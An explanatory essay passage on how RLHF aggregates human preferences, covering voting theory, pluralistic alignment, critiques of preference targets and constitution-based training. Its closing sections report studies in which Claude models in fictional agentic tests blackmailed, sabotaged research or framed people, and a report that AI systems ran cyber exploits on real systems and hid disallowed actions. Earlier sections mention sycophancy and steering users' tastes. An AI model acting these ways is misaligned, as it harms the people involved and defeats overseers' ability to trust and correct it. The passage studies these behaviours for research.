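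With one label per annotator, no method can have a better worst case than Nash learning, but that worst case can still be bad. If η is 20 in the example of the 60 and the 40, y wins most of the labels and Nash learning chooses it. The average utility is then 0.06 instead of 0.4, a distortion of 6.7, well within the bound of 10.

Part of the loss comes from answering everybody the same way. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. They prove that, with enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case bound on distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary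 Nash learning.

A developer can also ask each annotator to make the same comparison again on another day. This would show whether the annotators who split 70 to 30 over the goldfish poems were all torn or were firmly divided. Torn annotators would repeat their choice 58% of the time, while settled ones would always repeat it.

Halpern and colleagues describe more general results for people whose utilities are weighted sums of features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the whole mix of tastes in the population. A developer could then maximise total welfare, protect the worst off, or pursue any other goal that depends on people's utilities.

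The developer has to record who gave each label and use a method that takes this into account. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many labels each annotator gives, their lower bound still applies to any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules.

### How much like a vote it is

The Borda theorem assumes that the developer knows every win rate and that each response's score can be set independently. In practice, developers have labels for a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, often one label each, and the reward model estimates the rest from similar text. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that fitted scores followed the Borda count closely in a small synthetic test, where conditions were close to ideal. For a large reward model trained on thousands of different prompts, the theorem is better read as a description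 of a tendency than as a prediction about any particular pair.

The mathematics doesn't show that annotators have the standing of voters, either. Developers choose them, tell them what to look for, and can discard their labels. Annotators have a right to make decisions only under Coyne's authority model. The view is also a poor fit for questions of fact, such as the right dose of a drug.

Where values do differ, annotators may have a reason to lie. In the first example, B wins even though 55 people prefer A. If those 55 falsely rank B last and report A, C, B, then A's Borda score is still 0.55, while B's falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50. A now wins, and would win even if only 36 of the 55 lied. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this weakness from the Borda count.

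Other voting rules can also reward voters for lying about their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is true of every rule that picks one winner, without using chance, from at least three possible winners, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator.

Some rules avoid the theorem's result by using chance or by splitting up the decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and identifies two kinds of rule under which nobody gains by lying. A developer can pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences, or hold a separate vote on each choice between two actions that the system will face. People can't gain influence under either rule by exaggerating how much they care,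 so neither rule can give extra weight to those who really do care more.

Most hired annotators have little reason to try any of this, because they don't see the scores and one person's labels usually make little difference. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot would have more to gain.

A developer who avoids all these problems still has to decide what the rule should aim for. Gölz and colleagues judge methods by average utility. The usual justification for this standard is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also rely on. If each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

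The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone equal weight requires a way to compare utilities between people, which the distortion bounds assume. One can also reject the assumption about society. Many people think that when two patients equally need the only available kidney, tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. They rank the gamble above both of its outcomes, which violates the independence axiom.

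Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but someone who wants to protect the worst off will choose the first. The three-response example poses a similar choice, since a majority prefers A but B has the higher Borda score. If the 55 only slightly prefer A and the 45 strongly prefer B, B also has the higher total welfare, but if the 55 are the ones with strong preferences, A does. Asking annotators further questions could reveal how strongly each group feels, but the developer would still have to decide whether that should count.

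## The view that disagreement should be kept, not averaged

Pluralists argue that when people differ for good reasons, no single score should replace their separate preferences, however fairly a developer computes it. An election has to disappoint some voters because a town can have only one mayor, but a chatbot can give different people different responses. If 70 out of 100 people like rhyming couplets and the other 30 prefer a joking poem, the chatbot can give each group the kind it likes.

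The argument depends partly on the empirical claim that annotators disagree systematically. If dissenting labels were mostly mistakes, averaging would remove the mistakes and lose nothing of value.

### Evidence that annotators differ systematically

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. Participants described their background and what they wanted from AI, then talked to chatbots about anything they liked, their values, or something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, they had no guidelines on what counts as a good answer. The dataset links each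 of the 8,011 conversations to its participant's profile.

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. The average rating for this was 54, with ratings spread across the whole scale.

Participants' favourite models also varied. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Rankings from 100 people drawn at random also varied a lot, which weakens these shifts as evidence. There is stronger evidence in how often people chose the best model for the US sample when it appeared beside three random other models, which was only 45% of the time. But some of the other 55% must reflect models doing better on some prompts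 than others, or people rating inconsistently.

PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged the same responses. MultiPref has four annotators for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Annotators picked different winners in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

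The researchers then read samples of these split pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed, often giving more than one cause.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
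| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

The researchers judged that matters such as style and ambiguity influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This figure is rough because the three people who classified the examples agreed with each other only moderately. It is still evidence against treating disagreement as noise, though many of the disagreements are about length and layout, which few people would call a conflict of values.

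Ordinary reward models barely reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's pooled scores. On a five-point scale, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between paired responses when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when they were sharply divided. A policy trained on such scores learns to favor one response in contested pairs almost as strongly as in settled ones.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts both an average score and a spread for each response. Choices alone don't determine the scale of these scores, so the model uses the MultiPref annotators' ratings of their preference as strong, slight or absent. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Given one pair of responses that sharply divided annotators and another pair, it identified the divisive one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary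 Bradley-Terry model and 50% for guessing. It predicted which response people chose as accurately as the ordinary model did.

### What explains the differences

Demographics explain little of the variation in how people rate harm. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often links to self-harm. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Much of the variation is between requests, so traits could never have explained most of the total, but 6.9% is still low. It may also be too high, because the analysis fitted 24 predictors to only 100 people.

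GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings better from that person's own earlier ratings than from the group's averages. Its average error on the person's remaining ratings was about 20 points after seeing 100 of their ratings, compared with about 25 after seeing the group's averages instead. Part of the gain may come from learning that someone uses the top of the scale freely, which isn't a difference in values. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that telling a model the demographics of annotators it had never seen hardly improved its predictions over the text alone.

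The best evidence on culture comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests. The responses differed in whether they leaned towards religious tradition or secular reasoning, or towards security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a separate model for each country would still average over much disagreement.

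The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Their English responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive end and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This also limits what researchers can learn from labels, because annotators can choose only from the responses they are shown. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write together four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. In a test where another language model supplied the labels, training on these more varied responses taught models to express each set of values, while training on the usual ones mostly failed.

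The researchers used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. *PLURAL* (2026) is larger, with about 500,000 examples for 20 countries, but these are synthetic examples generated from answers to a survey of values, so nobody in those countries chose between the responses. In a blind evaluation, however, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan found that models trained on the data represented their national values better.

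None of these studies divides disagreement neatly into shares for demographics, culture and ambiguity. Ambiguous requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, but that share can't be added to Li and colleagues' figures, which are percentages of variance.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things a pluralist model could do.

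Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A developer could survey people on a question, group similar answers, and drop those that have too little support or break a safety rule. A good response would then cover all the remaining answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system had to combine the outputs of several models, each representing a community.

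Under *steerable pluralism*, the user or developer names a perspective and the model answers faithfully from it. A user could ask how a Kantian would view a white lie, or ask for advice consistent with their religion.

Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of people prefer poem A, it writes poem A 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it serves individual readers badly. A randomly chosen reader gets the poem they prefer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always writing poem A would satisfy 70% of readers, and letting each reader choose would satisfy all of them.

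### Juries and ensembles

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for tasks such as detecting abusive comments. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a given comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the software draws annotators who match, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict.

The make-up of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men would call a comment abusive. If women are a fifth of the annotators, 48% of the whole pool would call it abusive, and a majority vote would leave it up. On a jury with equal numbers of women and men, the figure would be 60%, and the comment would be removed. The developer still makes a contestable choice about whose views count, but makes it openly, so an outsider could rerun the case with a different jury and see whether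 the verdict changes.

In a 2025 paper, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed replacing the single reward model with an *ensemble*. The ensemble should satisfy pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If seven in ten annotators prefer poem A to poem B, seven of ten reward models should score A higher. An ensemble can also reproduce a Condorcet cycle if each of three reward models uses one of the cycle's three rankings.

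The ensemble doesn't need to be large. If a developer could draw 100 annotators at random and copy each one's preferences into a separate reward model, the ensemble's vote shares would typically be within about five percentage points of the population's. But in practice the developer has to learn the reward models from vote shares, without knowing who cast which vote.

That makes the method practical for anonymous data, but different populations can produce the same vote shares. If half of a population ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, every pair splits evenly. The same happens in a population where all six possible rankings are equally common. Y is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second, yet the same ensemble would be perfectly calibrated for both. The developer also needs a way to decide which reward model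 should guide the answer to each user.

### A reward for each user

Personalised training goes further and learns about each user separately. In one version, the developer adds ten learned vectors to the start of a user's prompt, where they act like extra words describing that person's taste. Each user's vectors are a weighted blend of components that all users share, so the system learns only the weights for each person. It also learns a generic set of vectors for users it has no data on.

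*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the people who had supplied the training preferences. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned and talked to four models from Meta's Llama family without knowing which was which. The ratings in the table below are on a 100-point scale, relative to the generic model.

| Model | Chosen as best first response | Difference in rating |
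|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training alone produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added the remaining 1.5 points, which was statistically significant, but the personalised and pooled models did not differ significantly when participants ranked them after full conversations. Personalisation might do better with more data, since the median PRISM participant supplied only six conversations. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly, because what someone asks about is a clue to what they like. The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to the strongest models, which would probably make better use of them.

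Predicting one person's judgments from a handful of examples is hard too. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models up to eight examples of an annotator's judgments and asked them to predict the same annotator's other judgments. With eight examples, the models were right 50% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness, compared with 46% and 48% when the examples came from a different annotator. The models evidently learned only a little about the individual. On harmlessness, guessing each annotator's most common answer did slightly better than the method did across all its settings.

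Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone can't be enough. They prove that even with unlimited examples, their model mispredicts some new users. They propose recording how long people take to choose, on the theory that response time reflects how strong a preference is. Their proof is narrower than their conclusion because it covers only a model with one simplified layer, which has to recover a person's tastes from a summary of their choices by a fixed linear rule. Under the paper's own assumptions, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited choices by one person would recover that person's tastes. Response times may still be very useful when a user has made only five choices.

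### Objections and replies

An assistant that learns what a user likes may also learn to agree with them. In the PRISM-X experiment, the two models trained on preferences scored half a point higher than the others on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. Participants rated sycophantic responses higher, and this held after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The half-point figure combines the pooled and personalised models, so it doesn't show that personalisation made the problem worse, and averaging evidently doesn't reliably prevent it.

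A pluralist can also restrict what the assistant personalises. Length, layout and technical level cause many of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*, and an assistant can adapt all of these without changing what it presents as true. On contested questions it could give an Overton response, which exposes users to views they don't hold. But a personal reward model fitted to someone's overall choices will learn their preference for being agreed with as well as their preferences about style. To avoid this, the developer would have to collect separate labels for style or penalise agreement directly.

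Another objection is that groups aren't uniform, so a model that adapts to "women" or "Brazilians" will stereotype their members. The evidence supports this worry. In PRISM-X, models given only a user's demographics averaged a rating of 52, compared with 59 for models given a summary of the user's own stated preferences and past conversations. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found differences within demographic groups and suggested that individual preferences may matter more than group membership in some datasets.

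The natural reply is to learn from individuals and keep group records to check who loses out. In PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated letting different samples of Americans choose one model for everybody. Samples of 100 white people chose models that did slightly better for the whole population than those chosen by representative samples, but worse for non-white participants. Without group records, a developer would have seen only the better average and preferred the all-white samples.

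Developers also have to decide how much support a view needs to be included. Suppose 60% of people hold one view on a question, 33% hold another and 7% hold a third. The third view would be included with a threshold of 5% but not 10%. No survey can settle which threshold is right. A low one risks presenting a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 were bad at this. Pluralists can fairly reply that averaging also limits which views count, less visibly, through the instructions to annotators and the choice of whom to hire, but this doesn't tell a developer which threshold to use.

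Finally, some questions need one answer for everyone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that a court has to issue a single binding ruling, and the answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the reader's taste. Requests that endanger other people also need one answer. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon shouldn't get them just because their personal reward model scores compliance above refusal.

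When a single decision has to be made, pluralists can only recommend keeping the individual judgments until then and combining them by a public rule, as a jury does. This brings back all the difficulties of choosing a voting rule. Pluralism reduces the number of questions that need a vote, perhaps by a lot, but it can't eliminate them.

### What would show that it works

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the three kinds of pluralism make different claims and need different evidence. A steerable model may change its answer when a user asks for a Catholic perspective and still misrepresent Catholics, so Catholics should judge the answer, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. A distributional model passes if its answers match a population's on questions it wasn't trained on. An Overton response passes if people on each side of a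 dispute think it states their view fairly.

To show that any of these serves people better than averaging, a study must compare it with a model trained on the same labels after pooling, as in PRISM-X. Beating a generic model shows only that extra training helps. The responses should be about equally long, and real people should judge them. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, it picked the same favourite model as the real person only 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

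The results should also show who gained. An average improvement of 1.5 points could mean that everyone was slightly happier, or that one person in ten was 15 points happier and the rest were unaffected. Pluralism predicts a pattern closer to the second, with the largest gains for people whose tastes are furthest from the average.

A flattering model could get the highest ratings at the end of a conversation, so those ratings aren't enough to show which approach is better. A trial could follow people for several months and check whether they made decisions they still endorsed, held fewer false beliefs, and could fairly describe views they rejected. The case for keeping disagreement would be strong if the people furthest from the average rated the pluralist model higher than the pooled one and did at least as well with it on these measures.

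## The view that preferences are the wrong target

Researchers who check whether people still endorse their decisions months later are no longer treating those people's ratings as final. Some critics go further and argue that an assistant shouldn't aim at preferences at all, whether the developer pools them, counts them as votes or keeps them separate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the fullest version of this argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They begin with what preferences leave out, and conclude that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. One can accept that preferences leave something out and still reject that conclusion.

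### What a preference leaves out

A preference only orders two options, so it records that a reader favours the rhyming goldfish poem but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore call "preference" a *thin* concept, in contrast to *thick* concepts such as honesty, humour and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

The reasons missing from preference labels matter when a model has to handle a new situation. Suppose one annotator picks the rhyming poem because a child could memorise it, and another picks it because they dislike the other poem's joke about a three-second memory. The labels are identical, but only the second reason would help much in writing a poem for someone whose grandmother has dementia. Sen's prisoners and Hirschman's smoker had already shown that the reasons for a choice can't always be inferred from the choice itself. Labels record only the decision, but Zhi-Xuan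 and colleagues add a model of what comes before it. In their model, people evaluate the options under several concepts, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide.

A developer might reply that a reward model can score honesty, humour and so on separately and then add up the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer first that many concepts aren't visible features of a text. For example, nobody can tell whether a research paper is novel without knowing the field. This answer is fairly weak against a reward model built from a language model, which contains a good deal of information about most fields. Their second answer is that adding up the scores assumes a gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another, and sometimes it may not.

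### Why a rational person may have no utility function

Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two. Slightly higher wages abroad may not settle the choice, which suggests that the options weren't equally good, because a small bonus would break a tie. If the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, their preferences violate the completeness axiom, and no utility function represents them.

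Defenders of the axiom argue that such a person is irrational because others can exploit them. The person prefers emigrating to emigrating after paying a pointless $1,000 fee, but can't rank staying against either. If they start with a plan to emigrate without the fee, they might agree to swap it for staying, and then to swap staying for emigrating with the fee, since neither swap gives them something they like less than what they have. They would then have paid $1,000 to return to their original plan.

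The philosopher Elliott Thornley and others reply that a person can avoid the trick by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has given up S refuses S−. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this convincing. But the rule makes what a person may choose now depend on what they refused earlier. Johan Gustafsson, who gives the most thorough defence of the axioms, thinks that a rational person's choices can't depend on the past in this way. The dispute is still open, but it is at least not obvious that rationality requires a utility function.

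A reward model still has to score both lives, just as it would have to score the incomparable cancer treatments that Fürnkranz and colleagues described. With a large tilt strength, even a small accidental gap between the scores would lead the policy to push users towards one life when they had no preference between the two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Much of what people ask chatbots is probably more like these tasks than like deciding whether to emigrate, so the objection to a single score applies to a limited part of RLHF's use, though perhaps the part with the highest stakes.

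### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

Even someone with complete preferences may have different ones next year. If the change comes from learning something, an assistant can aim at what the person would want if they were better informed. That doesn't work when their tastes or values change without any new information, because neither set of preferences corrects the other.

Suppose an assistant can suggest novels or short videos each evening. The user currently values the novels at 3 and the videos at 1. A month of videos would raise the value they place on videos to 6, while a month of novels would leave their tastes unchanged. Novels score higher by the user's present values, 3 to 1, but videos score higher by the values the user would have after each choice, 6 to 3.

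In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities. If the later self has weight w and the present self has weight 1 − w, the videos are worth 1 + 5w and the novels are worth 3, so the videos score higher whenever w is above 0.4. The example doesn't determine what w should be, so one person's preferences over time raise the same difficulty as the preferences of many annotators.

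The problem is harder when the assistant itself can change what its user wants. Micah Carroll, one of Zhi-Xuan's co-authors, and other colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Each objective either rewarded some influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be of much use. For instance, a ban on all influence would rule out a music teacher who helps a pupil to enjoy opera.

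Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related incentive. If an assistant tries to maximise its total score over a long relationship with a user, and it earns 5 points for a summary but 2 for fixing a program, it can score higher by steering the user towards asking for summaries.

Standard RLHF gives an assistant only a weak incentive to change users' tastes, because it scores each response separately. But when a developer trains on users' ratings, users whose tastes the assistant has changed provide the next round of labels, and the reward model has no record of what they liked before. Developers create the incentive more directly when they reward longer interactions or return visits.

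### Norms for a role

An assistant needs another standard for cases where preferences are missing or conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to know exactly what someone wants, doesn't pretend that a hard choice is easy, and puts a person's considered values ahead of a passing request. A good assistant also refuses to hurt other people on the user's behalf. The standard depends on the system's role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

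People who hold this view think RLHF already relies somewhat on norms rather than preferences. InstructGPT's contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they personally enjoyed them. On this reading, their labels are evidence about a norm, and it is a mistake to describe the result as alignment with anyone's preferences. A developer who agreed could keep the reward model and change only the questions that annotators answer.

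Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by the norms to negotiate them. This follows contractualism, the view that a rule is justified if the people who live under it could not reasonably reject it. For example, if most users said they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, a majority vote would allow it. But the copyright holders could reasonably object, so a fair agreement might give them a veto.

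They also expect people to agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on one scale for ranking every outcome. Groups that can't agree could run separate systems, if those systems do little harm to outsiders. Separate systems work for a dispute about how a chatbot should discuss religion with members of one church, but not for one about whether it should help people write political propaganda.

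Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reach a similar conclusion in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), but they start from what a developer owes to the people a system affects. They see alignment as a matter of treating people's claims fairly. If a user wants help with a damaging post about a neighbour, both people have claims on how the assistant responds. Following the user's intentions ignores the neighbour's claim. Telling the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it little guidance on whose claim should take priority, and gives the neighbour no reason to accept the result. Gabriel and Keeling therefore look for principles that come from a fair process, because people with different moral views may accept such a process even if they would have preferred another outcome.

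Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested one candidate for such a process in 2023. Participants in an online game harvested trees, some in better fields than others, and each chose a principle for an AI helper. Those who didn't yet know which field they would get were more likely to tell the AI to help the worst-off players, and more often gave fairness as their reason. The experiment shows that the process changes what people choose, but this doesn't by itself make their choice right.

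### The case for keeping people's choices

A defender of preference-based training can accept much of this and still ask who decides what a good assistant does. A norm such as "respect the user's considered values" doesn't settle how an assistant should respond when a dieter asks for a cake recipe, and whoever interprets it will rely on their own idea of what is good for the dieter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single powerful system built to serve everyone's combined preferences would probably impose its creators' values. A small team that writes norms for an assistant with millions of users creates a milder version of the same risk.

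People's choices can reveal such a team's mistakes. If users had consistently preferred a plain answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, InstructGPT's developers would have had good reason to reconsider their request for humility, even if it had seemed sensible in the guidelines.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have pointed out that people adapt their preferences to what they can get, so someone who has never had a chance of an education may say they don't want one. This is a good reason not to take every stated preference at face value, but the argument is easy to abuse. People can say "she would want something else if she knew better" about almost anyone they disagree with, and they usually don't have to live with the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' appeal to norms that people would hypothetically agree to has the same weakness. A developer has to predict what people would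 accept, and the obvious way to check the prediction is to ask them.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat preferences as evidence of people's values, and sensible defenders of preferences don't want a policy to maximise a fitted score without limit. But the two sides disagree about whether preferences or norms should prevail when people keep choosing something that a carefully considered norm forbids.

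### How a model learns from written principles

Developers have started to write down their norms in documents called constitutions or specifications. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known way to train on one in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then showed the model a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and asked it to criticise its answer and write a better one. The revised answer said that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers could repeat this step with more principles, and they then trained a model to give the revised answers directly.

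Next, this new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A language model judged which answer better fit a randomly drawn principle. The label was the probability this judge assigned to each answer, so it could be 80% to 20% instead of just a choice of the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and to people's labels for helpfulness, then followed the same remaining steps as in ordinary RLHF.

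When principles replace annotators as the source of preferences, a developer can accidentally give one concern extra weight by writing several principles about it. Many of the original sixteen principles were close variants of each other. Suppose twelve of the sixteen are about harm, and a cautious answer has an 80% chance of winning under each, while the other four are about preachiness, and it has a 10% chance under each. The average is 62.5%, so the cautious answer gets the higher score. If the developer merges the twelve harm principles into three, the average falls to 40% and the other answer wins, even though the constitution covers the same concerns.

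OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, from December 2024, uses the text more directly. A model reasons about the relevant rules before it answers. The developer then trains it on that reasoning with the rules removed from the prompt, so it learns to recall them. A judging model that can see the rules then scores further answers. In both methods, a model decides what words like "harmful" mean in a particular case, based partly on what it learned from earlier human labels.

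In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that constitutions work because they consist mainly of prohibitions. On this view, an answer either contains instructions for a weapon or doesn't, and each new prohibition can only narrow the range of acceptable answers. Cheng offers no new experiments. The argument fits weapons better than most subjects, since harm is often a matter of degree. Prohibitions can also conflict. A rule against withholding urgent safety information and a rule against discussing drug doses might leave no acceptable answer for a parent whose child has swallowed some pills. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences.

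### Who chose the principles

Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group of people should redo the work. Anthropic itself chose the principles in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2023, drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, rules from DeepMind and other sources. OpenAI's staff write its Model Spec, first published in 2024.

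In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried a more public approach called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans, selected to be roughly representative, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. Participants also contributed more than 1,100 statements of their own. Software sorted people into two groups by their voting patterns, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported.

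Their measure scores a statement by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with it. If 90% of a group of 800 people and 30% of a group of 200 support a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.27. A statement with 65% support in both groups ranks higher, at 0.42. This protects the smaller group, but it also tends to remove the questions on which people most need a decision. It left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

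About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid, which fits poorly with Cheng's account. Anthropic trained a model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and maths, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public version showed less bias on a benchmark covering nine social categories. The exercise was only an experiment, but Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from it to the constitution for Claude 3.

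In a consultation it reported in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank responses to contested prompts and explain their rankings. It compared these with the rankings a model gave when applying the Model Spec, and used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some of the changes and rejected others, including one that would have allowed tailored political content on a large scale. The rankings were much like the labels in RLHF, but OpenAI used them to revise rules that outsiders can read and dispute, rather than to train a reward model.

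In Coyne's terms, both companies treated the public mainly as a source of evidence. The authority model would require each company to promise to follow the participants' decisions about its products, and neither did.

### Whether the training carries over

A written principle is useful only if the model follows it in situations that its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Earlier Claude models had sometimes done these things. The researchers mostly blamed the safety training, which had consisted largely of RLHF on ordinary chats and hadn't prepared the models to act as agents.

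Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted the instructions before training. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second set it more often explained why. Choosing examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse than using the first set, probably because that reward model was inaccurate in such situations.

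A quite different set of examples matched the best result from the earlier ones with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Claude drafted each answer, then reread the conversation next to the relevant section of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section. The rate of misbehaviour was about 1% with the rewriting step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

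These results support the claim that models learn something from reasons that they don't learn from choices alone. They don't show whether constitutions work better than human preferences, because the experiments mostly compared different kinds of AI-written text. The main tests also covered only a few kinds of fictional scenario. A model that still commits blackmail in 19% of tests hasn't reliably absorbed its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its rewards.

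Seven months later, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These observations are compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over much further than the rest, but they make it hard to assume that a good constitution produces a model that follows it.

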